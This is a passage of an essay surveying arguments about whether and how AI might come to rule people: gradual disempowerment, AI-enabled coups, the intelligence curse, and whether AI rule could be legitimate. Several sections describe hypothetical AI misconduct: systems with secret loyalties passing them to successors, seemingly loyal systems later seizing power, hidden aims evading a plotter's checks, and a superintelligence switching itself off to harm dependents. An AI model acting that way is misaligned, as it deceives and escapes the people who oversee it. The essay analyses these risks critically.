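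It may also be unclear who or what is making the decisions, since gradual disempowerment could involve millions of AI systems with different owners. Those systems could still rule directly. A country's thousands of judges together produce binding decisions, under rules about whose ruling prevails, and AI systems spread across the ministries and courts could work in a similar way. But if people lost influence only because AI-run companies outspent them, the result would be closer to a market than to a government. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario could therefore end in direct rule or in something closer to rule in the general sense.

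Gradual disempowerment would still differ from Postman's technopoly. In a technopoly, people come to want what technology can supply, though they might be able to get something else if they wanted it. After gradual disempowerment, people might want the same things as before but have no way to get them.

Nobody can yet measure how far a society has gone in handing power to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that, even for military AI alone, disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. Without one, it's easy to count every use of AI as a step towards disempowerment.

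### Slow damage that ends in collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) had already proposed a slow route to catastrophe. She contrasts the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock brings it down. She compares the second to the way small greenhouse gas emissions add up to a large effect.

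She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments can't coordinate a response, partly because nobody believes what they're told, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

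Kasirzadeh's scenario has a similar starting point to that of Kulveit and colleagues, but it ends with the economy and the state collapsing, rather than continuing to run without serving people. Such a collapse wouldn't be rule by AI, since no system would be making decisions that anyone carried out.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from past collapses of civilizations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, which is why a local outbreak of COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread so widely, but it is weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible. The same connections can also deliver help, as they did when vaccines reached most of the world within a few years.

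### Would people put up with it?

In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book on AI, the biophysicist Gregory Stock suggests that people wouldn't need persuading to hand power to AI. He jokes that they are already doing what a moderately clever AI system would get them to do if it wanted to make them its minions: building power stations and chip factories, digging up rare earth minerals and putting AI in charge of their weapons, all while believing that it is serving them.

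Stock is right that many people work extremely hard to extend what AI can do, but they do it for pay, for profit or out of curiosity, on the orders of other people. Farmers also spend their lives looking after wheat, and wheat doesn't rule them. Stock mostly describes rule in the general sense.

Stock then imagines how a superintelligence might get rid of people, although he doesn't believe in such doomsday scenarios. It would wait a century while people built it into everything they depended on, and then turn itself off. This part of the story is more useful because it shows how dependence can let an AI system harm people by using the off switch, which they normally think of as their protection.

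In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that people would be much less compliant than Kasirzadeh or Kulveit and colleagues assume. He says their scenarios include only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss makes the next one more likely, and leave out the opposing kind, in which a loss makes people angry and they organize, strike or vote to reverse it. In his view, this makes the scenarios technologically determinist and treats society as passive.

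His historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, when farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage training data, and the 2023 strike by Hollywood screenwriters, who won limits on how studios could use AI. The people AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than farm labourers were.

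Jedlička expects the reaction to begin before AGI exists. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, the belief that superintelligence is coming could change what people do about it. He calls this reaction a "social singularity" if it becomes strong enough to redirect the development or control of AI. It might even prevent the superintelligence that people predicted. He also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world, since the United States, the European Union and China have different laws and traditions. This matters for the removal test because a country that had given away too much power could still learn from one that hadn't.

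The scenarios do include some conflict, despite the charge that they contain none. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution and explain why AI might prevent it, and Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it. But Jedlička is right that resistance in both accounts either fails or makes things worse, and neither account gives much reason to expect this outcome every time.

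But his own evidence is mixed. He acknowledges that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only a short-lived direct impact. He cites a study in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and he expects some people to become loyal defenders of AI. He says that failed revolts might strengthen the existing order for decades, and that gradual disempowerment could go on for a long time before any unrest.

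Kulveit and colleagues also argue that those who resist the pressure to use AI will eventually lose out to those who don't. This is Dafoe's competitive mechanism again, and it is more convincing for two companies selling the same product in a market without rules than for countries. Suppose two countries start out equal, and the one that limits AI grows by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 6. After fifty years, the cautious country's economy is about a quarter the size of its rival's but more than four times its original size, so its people have fallen behind without becoming poor. They would lose their independence only if the rival used its lead against them, which has happened often enough to be a serious worry.

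If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people have influence because they are needed, strikes and boycotts will work best early on, when the danger is hardest to see. The screenwriters, for example, could win a strike because studios still needed them.

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) provides a formal model of automation and revolt, which both sides of this argument lack. Workers in the model decide whether to join an uprising, which succeeds if enough of them join. A worker who stays at home gets the wage *w*, while one who joins bears a cost *c* and receives a reward *b* if the uprising succeeds. If the chance of success is *p*, joining is worthwhile when *pb* − *c* is greater than *w*. The reward is proportional to the income from capital, so workers have more reason to revolt when a larger share of income goes to capital.

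The earlier figures show how strong this effect can be. If *c* is zero and the reward is twice the income from capital, workers at first give up 60 for a chance at 80, so they need a better than 75 per cent chance of success. After the change they give up 100 for a chance at 1,800, so a chance above about 6 per cent is enough. They are far more willing to revolt even though they are richer, which supports Jedlička.

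The state's next steps support him less. Individual firms ignore how their automation raises the risk of revolt, so they automate more than the owners of capital would want as a group. A state that acts for those owners can restrain automation, buy workers off or repress them. Buying workers off gets more expensive as labour's share of output falls, while repression costs a roughly fixed proportion of output. Suppose repression costs 10 per cent of output, and workers stay quiet if they get 30 per cent. Once labour's share drops below 20 per cent, repression is cheaper. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the economy ends up with repression in the long run, unless repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak. Even if the society starts as a democracy, the owners of capital eventually favour a coup.

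A model can't show that this will happen, and governments have reacted in different ways. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that the Mexican state repressed miners who feared losing their work to machines, while American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers. Rulers have sometimes held back the machines instead. Elizabeth I refused to support William Lee's knitting machine because she thought it would ruin her poorer subjects. Her refusal only delayed the machine's spread, and two centuries later the Luddites were smashing machines based on it.

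The model assumes that repression is difficult because it takes an army willing to act against fellow citizens. AI that could do the work of soldiers and police would make repression easier, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, and attractive sooner. Conflict might therefore interrupt gradual disempowerment without restoring people's influence. But in this model, the owners of the machines rule, because the state acts for them.

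## The view that whoever commands the AI would rule

Some writers think that talk of machines ruling people obscures the people who would own or command the machines. On this view, an AI army would be a tool, and whoever gave it orders would rule. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

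### Rulers need people who can refuse

Even dictators rely on people who can refuse orders, as the Soviet commandos did in 1991. Officials in a democracy can also refuse. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy refused too. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals helped cause an outcry that forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office within a year.

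Refusal is a serious obstacle when an order needs many people to obey it. Suppose an illegal order will work only if ten commanders all obey, and each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11 per cent. If ten copies of the same AI system replaced them, the copies would probably all decide the same way, so the chance would stay near 80 per cent.

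However, real officers don't decide independently. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. A small part of an army can therefore succeed if everyone else believes it has already won. The same tendency protects mature democracies, where officers expect their colleagues to uphold the constitution. Of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, very few were in such countries.

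An army of machines wouldn't have these expectations unless somebody built them in. That could make a coup much easier or much harder. If developers had trained the system to refuse unlawful orders, all ten copies would probably refuse together, and a plotter couldn't win them over one at a time.

A new ruler also needs people's cooperation after the coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied and the country couldn't function without them. If AI could do the work, a ruler could ignore such discontent for much longer.

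Davidson also worries about elected leaders who dismantle the limits on their own power, as happened in Venezuela. Such a leader has to keep a broad coalition together and justify each step to it, but wouldn't have to persuade AI officials.

### Three risk factors

The Forethought report identifies three ways in which AI could remove these checks.

One possibility is that AI systems in an army or a government could be loyal to a single leader. This might happen without anyone planning a coup. A head of state has a legitimate claim to command the army, and in a crisis there may be little time to argue about the details. Developers might train military robots to follow both the law and the president without deciding which to obey when they conflict. Davidson told AXRP that programming such robots to obey the commander-in-chief might be completely legal in the United States.

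AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Such a system would appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that made it. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass on a secret loyalty, and a ministry might eventually buy one of those successors without knowing about it. This is the most speculative of the three factors. In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, and they expected detection methods to improve.

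The remaining factor is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. A politician with far better strategic advice than any opponent could gain power even if the army and the civil service used no AI. Access could narrow because few companies can afford to build the best systems. It could narrow further inside those companies if AI replaced the researchers who now need to use them, leaving only a few executives with full access. But exclusive access depends on a large lead. If rivals can match the best systems within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, it wouldn't last long, although a few months might be enough to gain power if AI were improving very quickly.

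Davidson and his co-authors call the risk "alarmingly high" but think countermeasures could make it very low. They explain well why a coup would become easier, but their argument is a much weaker guide to how likely one is, since that depends on what governments install and who is in charge at the time.

### Carvalho's new elite

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), begins with a cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt rescues the American economy in exchange for supreme power. Carvalho thinks the yogurt is better interpreted as the human elite that AI will create than as AI itself, which is what most viewers would assume. He asks who would control the people who control the AI, and presents his answer as a worst case, not a forecast.

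In his scenario, governments want economic growth and fear falling behind China, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. They also help finance the companies and guard their secrets. With cheap capital and lighter regulation, the companies buy up suppliers and customers until they control much of the economy.

Other firms come to depend on the AI companies. Suppose an insurer spends $10 million a year on its claims department, and an AI company offers to do the work for $4 million. The insurer accepts and dismisses its claims staff. The AI company can then raise its price to $10 million, or somewhat more, because going back would mean paying the old wages plus the cost of hiring and training new staff. A second AI company offering the same service for $4 million would prevent this price increase.

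Carvalho's argument about concentration therefore depends on whether the leading companies have a "moat", or lasting protection from competitors. If they do, they could also refuse service to a firm or a whole country, which he compares to a national strike. AI companies would gain the power to strike as workers lost it. He thought a moat had become less likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. Even without a moat, large profits might go to companies that sell products built on AI, just as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than the makers of its equipment did.

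Carvalho's argument about democracy doesn't depend on anyone having a lasting advantage over competitors. European elites shared wealth and votes in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because unrest threatened their safety and stopped their factories. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Carvalho expects this pressure to weaken once machines can replace workers. He imagines a family that owns a car factory, which today sells cars, employs people and pays tax. With advanced AI, the family could make robots instead and have them grow its food and maintain its houses, leaving the state no sales or wages to tax. He points out that even a feudal lord needed peasants, a steward and a blacksmith.

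It's hard to believe that many families could live like this. The robots would need chips, metals and electricity, so the family would have to trade with other people unless it owned most of an economy. It would also need somebody to stop others from taking the factory. Carvalho has firmer evidence on repression. He cites Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that it helped them suppress further unrest. This is good evidence that AI can already help governments control protest, but we can't infer from it whether elites in a democracy would try to end elections.

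### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a state that lives on AI revenue to one that lives on oil. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have worse governments, and to do less for ordinary citizens, than countries with more varied economies. Laine made the underlying argument in an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, where he wrote that labour-replacing AI "reduces the incentives for society to care about humans" and entrenches those who already have power.

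Suppose, for example, that educating a child costs a government $100,000 and raises the tax that child pays over a lifetime by $150,000. Even a government that cared only about money would pay for schools. If AI reduced the extra tax to $30,000, the government would lose $70,000 on each child. It would then pay for schools only if it valued education for other reasons, or if voters could make it do so.

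The analogy holds best for revenue. The Forethought report makes the same comparison and adds that citizens whose taxes the state no longer needs would find it harder to resist a coup.

Evidence from oil states is hard to interpret. People often contrast Norway with Congo, which has suffered despite its minerals. Simon Lermen, commenting on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse*, objects that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the contrast to prove that good institutions made the difference.

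The Gulf states also complicate the idea that people have influence because a state needs them. In Qatar, foreigners do most of the work but have no vote, and the state can deport those who cause trouble. Qatari citizens do far less of the work, yet they get free schooling and secure government jobs. So being needed gives workers little power if each is easy to replace and they can't organise. And a ruling family may have reasons to look after its citizens even when it doesn't need their taxes.

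The analogy also fails in two ways that affect who would rule. Oil stays valuable as long as people want to burn it, but an AI company's profits may disappear when a competitor builds something better or cheaper, so a state that relied on those profits might be less secure than an oil state. An oil state also controls the wells on its territory, while most countries have no leading AI company, and Carvalho expects them to have trouble taxing foreign ones. These countries could lose the income tax their workers used to pay without gaining AI revenue to replace it.

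In another respect, the comparison with oil may understate the danger of AI. A ruler can use oil money to pay soldiers but can't be sure they will shoot when ordered, whereas AI could supply both the money and the soldiers.

### Predictions of superintelligence as a claim to authority

Davidson, Carvalho, and Drago and Laine all discuss what people might do with very advanced AI. James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks people are already gaining power from AI that doesn't exist yet. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, he called the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power".

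He argues that the heads of AI companies warn of a catastrophe, insist that the technology is coming anyway, and present themselves as the people responsible enough to build it. If governments believe them, the companies get money, light regulation and a large say in policy. In the terms used earlier, the companies would be turning influence into authority. Meanwhile, governments pay less attention to harm that AI is already doing, for example to warehouse workers whose every movement is monitored by software.

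Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looks for this pattern in two essays from the autumn of 2024. One is *The Intelligence Age*, about a thousand words long, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The other is *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

- The writer distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict that AI could double the human lifespan.
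- He makes AGI look like the next step in history. Altman puts the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, as if no company had chosen to build it.
- He admits that there are risks, but the admission doesn't change his conclusion.
- He makes his company seem indispensable without advertising it, partly by using "we" for both the company and humanity.

Barkett thinks the similarity is revealing because competitors have good reason to sound different. But two essays are a small sample, and both belong to a genre that favours grand statements. A comparison with essays by professors, or by railway owners in the 1840s, would help to show whether the moves come from running an AI company. Also, if a chief executive is selling something whether he ignores risk or discusses it, no essay could count against the theory. Barkett answers that a genuine admission would narrow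 the claims that follow it. That's a reasonable test, but Amodei arguably passes part of it, since he lists five limits on what AI could achieve, including the speed of experiments and the laws of physics. Barkett also acknowledges that he has no evidence about how readers responded to either essay, so he hasn't shown that the essays gave anyone authority.

O'Sullivan's argument has a similar gap, because a prediction can be true even if a company profits from it. Good worried about ultraintelligent machines in 1965, when he had none to sell, and Yudkowsky and Soares want companies to stop building superintelligence, which wouldn't make those companies richer. O'Sullivan makes a stronger point when he asks who benefits from the belief that AGI is inevitable, because people who believe it are less likely to ask whether anyone should build it.

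One of O'Sullivan's examples supports Davidson's view better than his own. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Many employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire them and Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that the affair was about profit, but it also shows how much power the staff had because the company couldn't function without them. If AI had been doing their work, they would have had far less influence over who ran OpenAI.

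### Could the ruler overrule the machine?

Suppose one person has seized a country, and AI systems now fight, police and administer for her. If the systems comply when she cancels an order, she has the last word, and they don't rule directly. Her complete dependence on them doesn't change that by itself. Kings have depended on their armies for thousands of years, but the armies haven't always ruled.

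She would struggle to know what to overrule. If the systems decide a million cases a day and she spends five minutes on each one she reviews, she can review 144 in a twelve-hour day, or about one in 7,000. For the rest, she has to rely on general instructions and reports. Dictators who rule through people have the same problem, but their ministers, generals and spies are often rivals who inform on one another. Copies of a single AI system might all leave the same thing out of their reports. She could buy systems from several developers and have them check one another, but then she would have to trust more developers.

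Removing the systems would be harder still. Without them she would have no army, and she would face the people she had oppressed. So she might be able to overrule any particular decision but not get rid of the systems that made it. She would still be the ruler as long as they gave her accurate information and followed her orders. If they controlled which facts reached her, her approval would be a formality, like the tax inspector's signature.

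Letting AI refuse orders, as a protection against human tyrants, would also give it some authority. Davidson and his co-authors want military AI to refuse certain orders even when a commander insists that they are lawful. A system that did this reliably would make the final decision on those orders, though its veto would be narrow and a legislature could presumably change the rules behind it.

The clearest case of a human ruler giving way to direct rule by AI might come after the ruler's death. The Forethought report warns that coup leaders could use AI to pursue their goals far into the future. If AI systems went on enforcing a dead leader's instructions, and no living person had the right or the ability to change them, the systems would pass all three tests for direct rule, even though they were still loyal to that leader.

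### Whether a coup would make an AI takeover easier

A ruler might also lose control during her lifetime. Davidson and his co-authors point out that somebody could stage a coup with AI systems that only seem loyal, and rule for a while before the systems seized power for themselves. By then the new ruler would have weakened the courts, the legislature and the human army, and put the weapons under the systems' control, so people would have lost most of their means of resisting the AI.

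Something similar happened in thirteenth-century Egypt. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built a large corps of Mamluks, slave soldiers who owed their position to him. Shortly after he died, they killed his son, and Mamluk sultans then ruled Egypt until 1517. The Mamluks were people with ambitions of their own, and the dispute is over whether AI systems would have anything similar.

The usual reply is that a plotter would have a strong reason to check whether the AI shares their aims. Davidson and his co-authors agree that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI whose aims obviously differ from theirs. The danger comes from systems that hide the difference, and a plotter working in secret can't easily ask outside experts to look for it.

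Suppose, to use invented numbers, there is a 10 per cent chance that the system has hidden aims and would take power if it could. If it had a 20 per cent chance of succeeding with other institutions intact, the overall risk would be 2 per cent. If a coup raised its chance of success to 90 per cent, the overall risk would be 9 per cent. To bring that back to 2 per cent, the plotter would have to check the system well enough to reduce the chance of hidden aims from 10 per cent to about 2.

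Lermen's broader objection applies to the intelligence curse as well as to coups. He thinks scenarios of mass unemployment under a few powerful owners assume that AI will become able to do every job and then stop improving before it becomes dangerous. If he's right, human rulers might command such systems only briefly. But an AI system could be good enough to replace soldiers and officials without being able to outwit the person giving it orders. The Mamluks served sultans in Egypt for decades before they took the throne, and nobody knows how long the comparable stage would last with AI.

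## Whether rule by AI could be legitimate

Almost everyone in the debate so far treats rule by AI as something to prevent, but some people would welcome a wiser ruler. They can draw on the argument that those who know best should govern, which philosophers have debated for more than two thousand years. Much of what philosophers have said about experts also applies to machines.

### The case for a wiser ruler

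Plato argued in the *Republic* that philosophers should govern the city because they understood what was good for it. He would have denied them private property and families, so that they would have nothing to gain from governing badly. Estlund (2008) gives a medical version of the argument in *Democratic Authority*, saying that when a patient's life is at stake, hardly anything could be more foolish than voting on the treatment. Estlund defends democracy, but he admits that the idea of it "is not naturally plausible".

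Plato's guardians would still have been human, so they would have got tired, overrated themselves and favoured their friends. An AI system would not tire, and it would have no friends to favour or election to win. It might also judge better. Danaher cites research in which algorithms predicted better than human experts in certain fields. Suppose judges decide 500,000 bail applications a year and get 12 per cent wrong, while an AI system would get 8 per cent wrong. Rejecting the system on principle would then mean accepting 20,000 more wrong decisions a year.

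Rule by AI might also be fairer. Danaher reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automated decisions could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Zarsky even suspects that some unease about automation comes from majorities who would rather have officials biased in their favour. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, since programmers can build in their own biases, but he thinks careful design could reduce them.

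Few writers argue outright that AI should rule, but some come close. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2015 that people would want to be "the family pet" of intelligent machines. A 2026 opinion piece on the American news site Common Dreams argues that people imagine a superintelligence as ruthless because their own rulers have been. It suggests that a truly greater intelligence would show more restraint and generosity, and would value things that markets don't price, such as aquifers and childhoods, though it concedes that nothing guarantees this. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) offers the most careful defence, arguing that a friendly superintelligence might sometimes be right to overrule the whole of humanity.

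Some of these advantages are less secure than they look. A system trained by a company may favour that company, and training may produce aims that nobody intended. A single system would also repeat the same mistake in every courtroom, while a thousand judges make different ones. And people would have to know that the system was wiser. No program can check a judgment about whether a country should spend more on its old people or its children, as it could check a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

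### Why knowing better doesn't make anyone the boss

Suppose, though, that the machine really does know best. Philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy", and Danaher sets out the argument for it, which Estlund wants to defeat, in four steps:

1. There are standards for judging political decisions that don't depend on the procedure that produced them.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which decisions meet those standards.
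3. If so, a procedure is more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when authority lies with a knowledgeable elite.

Many democrats dispute the first two steps. As Lippert-Rasmussen notes in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), some say political answers are a matter of personal preference, and others say knowledge of the right answers is spread evenly. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive. If no law were better than any other, civil rights campaigners would have been mistaken to think they were fighting for better laws. And if some answers are better, it's hard to believe that everyone is equally good at finding them.

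Estlund rejects the third step instead. Patients defer to a doctor's expertise, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from their consent, and most people have never consented to their government. He calls inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Being right about tax policy does not give a person authority, which Estlund defines as the moral power to create duties by giving commands. Nor does it give them legitimacy, which he defines as the moral permissibility of issuing and enforcing those commands because of the process that produced them.

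Estlund thinks a claim to rule has to be acceptable to people with a wide range of reasonable views, including mistaken ones. Even if the Pope had a direct line to God, Catholic doctrine wouldn't justify coercing atheists, because atheists can reasonably doubt that he has one. Estlund doesn't count objections from people who are crazy or vicious, or who think their race should rule the others.

Much then depends on who counts as reasonable, which Estlund leaves partly open. A defender of AI rule could argue that doubting a system would be unreasonable once it had been right about ten thousand policies in a row. But such a record can only cover questions where people eventually find out who was right. A reasonable person might accept from the record that the system can forecast inflation and still be unsure whether it should decide how much inflation to accept in exchange for more jobs.

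Estlund gives another reason for doubt in Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan about giving economically educated people more power. Educated people might share some trait that distorts their moral judgement. Researchers can correct for race, class, gender and religion, but there may be other traits nobody has thought of. Estlund claims only that a reasonable citizen could suspect this. A citizen could also reasonably suspect it of AI systems that a few companies had trained on much the same text.

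In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's acceptability test came close to assuming that democracy was right. He has a point, because a majority orders people about too. Estlund grants this in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) and says that bosses can be legitimate, but that knowing best doesn't make them so.

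Estlund also doesn't think that fairness alone justifies democracy. Tossing a coin between two policies would be perfectly fair, since everyone would equally have no influence on the result, and it would be much cheaper than an election. People object to it because they expect voters to decide somewhat better than a coin would. So a democracy that kept making terrible decisions would lose part of its claim to authority, but that authority wouldn't pass to a machine.

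The philosopher Jason Brennan tries to avoid the fallacy, as Caplan explains in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, by arguing that incompetence might disqualify people from ruling others even if expertise doesn't entitle anyone to rule. Everybody might look incompetent next to a superintelligence, but competence is usually a minimum standard, so a good pilot doesn't become unfit to fly when a better one joins the airline.

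AI could still have a smaller role. The philosopher Anne Jeffrey defends a limited epistocracy, in which expert institutions issue directives that leave citizens several workable options. Similarly, an AI system could draw up three affordable pension plans and let voters choose one. Voters would make the final choice, but the system would have a lot of influence over their options.

### Danaher's argument about algorithms

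Danaher adapts Estlund's worry to software. Governments may adopt algorithms because they get better results, which is the same reason for preferring experts. His argument has three steps:

1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, that reliance threatens legitimacy.

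The first step reflects his view that legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. Judging a court only by its results would let it mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate, while judging it only by its procedure would let it keep reaching terrible verdicts as long as it treated everyone with respect.

Danaher separates this concern about opacity from the more familiar one about secret data collection. Even if everyone gave a tax authority permission to use their data, they might still be unable to follow how its software reached a decision. Danaher doesn't think it's enough for taxpayers to know that the software picks likely evaders. He thinks they need to be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though not every detail. Trade secrets and government secrecy often prevent this. It may also be impossible to explain the decisions of systems that learn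 their own rules from data, and each program usually works in combination with many others.

The critic Evgeny Morozov urged people to resist such systems. Danaher doubts that resistance could succeed everywhere, because the technology is already part of daily life and people hardly notice it. He also doubts that resisting would be right, since it would mean giving up gains such as better tax collection and more efficient electricity grids. He therefore considers ways of keeping both the algorithms and the public's role.

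| Proposal | How it might help | Danaher's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Officials or judges check the software's decisions | They may not understand them, and if they rely on specialists, the specialists gain the power |
| Mental enhancement | Drugs or implants help citizens follow complex decisions | Modest improvements wouldn't be enough for systems with billions of pieces of data |
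| "Sousveillance" | Citizens record officials and so have evidence of their own | A recording doesn't explain an algorithm's reasoning |
| Personal algorithms | Citizens' own software interprets the government's | They would depend on its designers and might simply defer to it |

He also considers merging people's minds with machines, but finds it too speculative. It might also eliminate the separate individuals whose participation it was meant to preserve. He is most hopeful about combining review with enhancement. The law would allow only systems that the ablest people could understand, and enhancement would bring everyone else up to their level. But he doubts the enhancements would arrive in time.

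Personal algorithms now exist in the form of chatbots. Danaher's evidence against them came from chess. The strongest human players didn't make the best human-computer teams, because they second-guessed the computer too often. A taxpayer who asks a chatbot to explain an audit letter is in a better position than those players, because she wants to understand the decision and not just to win. She can use an accurate explanation in an appeal, but she may have no way to tell whether the explanation is accurate.

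Danaher's standard also counts against human government, since few citizens can follow how a central bank sets interest rates. He replies that deference to experts is a compromise that people should give up if they can. His reply is consistent, but it makes opacity a matter of degree, and some algorithms may be easier to question than some committees.

### Whether opacity is the real problem

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, shares the intuition that government by algorithm would be illegitimate but argues that Danaher's explanation for this is too simple. In Volkov's view, opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of obligations and of the public's rights. Algorithms don't seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant sense, so standards designed for human rulers apply to them with less force. Volkov concludes that critics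 of algorithmic government need a new argument, not that such government is legitimate.

A minister who won't say why she gave a contract to a particular firm owes the public an explanation, and her silence may be hiding a bribe. If software had picked the firm, it couldn't have taken a bribe, and it's odd to say that software owes anyone anything.

But a person installed the software, and Lazar (2022) argues that people with power must be able to explain their decisions to their political community, including the computational tools they used. Otherwise its members can't tell whether anyone is exercising that power legitimately. The minister can't escape this duty by buying a program, any more than she could by hiring a consultant who refused to explain his advice. Lazar also treats this kind of publicity as part of what legitimacy is, so he would say that opacity matters in itself as well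 as because of the other wrongs it leads to. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) similarly understands legitimacy as a relation between decision-makers and the people subject to them. On that view, citizens remain part of the relation even when a machine becomes the decision-maker.

Volkov's argument is stronger under direct rule, where no person is left to answer for the system. But it also casts doubt on the machine's authority. A storm that destroys a house violates no duty, but nobody has a duty to obey a storm. If an AI system can't owe people anything, it's hard to see how it could have a right to their obedience. If it is enough like a person to have that right, it presumably owes them reasons too. A constitution binds people without owing them anything, but its authority depends on people who adopted it, interpret it and can amend it. So Volkov may be right that opacity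 isn't the root of the problem, and a better candidate is that nobody is answerable.

Timcke (2025) requires equality before the law, the consent of the governed and sufficient justification. Software that treats two identical tax returns differently fails the test of equality, even if no one can blame the software. Karpova (2025), in *Algorithmic Authority and Moral Responsibility*, traces the authority of algorithms to computation, whereas older kinds of authority came from expertise or institutions. Computation may explain why people defer to algorithms, but it doesn't give people a reason to obey them, since even a program that picks names at random performs computation.

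Consent is the most awkward of Timcke's conditions, because existing governments don't strictly meet it either. Suppose 60 per cent of voters chose to install an AI ruler permanently. The other 40 per cent wouldn't have agreed, and eighty years later hardly anyone alive would have voted on it. John Stuart Mill argued that people can't freely sell themselves into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was the reason for respecting their choices. A permanent handover has the same defect, and it also binds people who haven't been born. Giving a system an official title, as Albania did when it named an AI minister in 2025, wouldn't fix this.

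### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to an AI ruler even if it were fair, open and kind. In an interview with Persuasion, he traces his idea of freedom to the Romans, who illustrated it with a slave whose master is gentle. The slave may do as he likes all day, but he isn't free, because he still has a master. On this view, one person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if he never does. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to follow the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them. So a law can restrict people without dominating them, as long as they can effectively contest it.

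Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence. He starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people were lucky, the computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow thinks the many researchers who have since looked for ways to make a superintelligence friendly are missing the point, because people would still be pets even if their owner were kind. Even if the system consulted people and did what they asked, it could stop whenever it chose.

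He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People living at a machine's mercy would have good reason to flatter it, much as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them. Someone who understands freedom only as the absence of interference will miss this problem, because the machine might never interfere.

Luck replies that Sparrow's argument also applies to God. As many philosophers conceive of him, God has more power than any machine, and people couldn't remove him either. So anyone who accepts the argument should also hope that God doesn't exist. Believers who want to avoid that conclusion have to give up one of the argument's premises, and Luck suggests the premise that people should want complete freedom.

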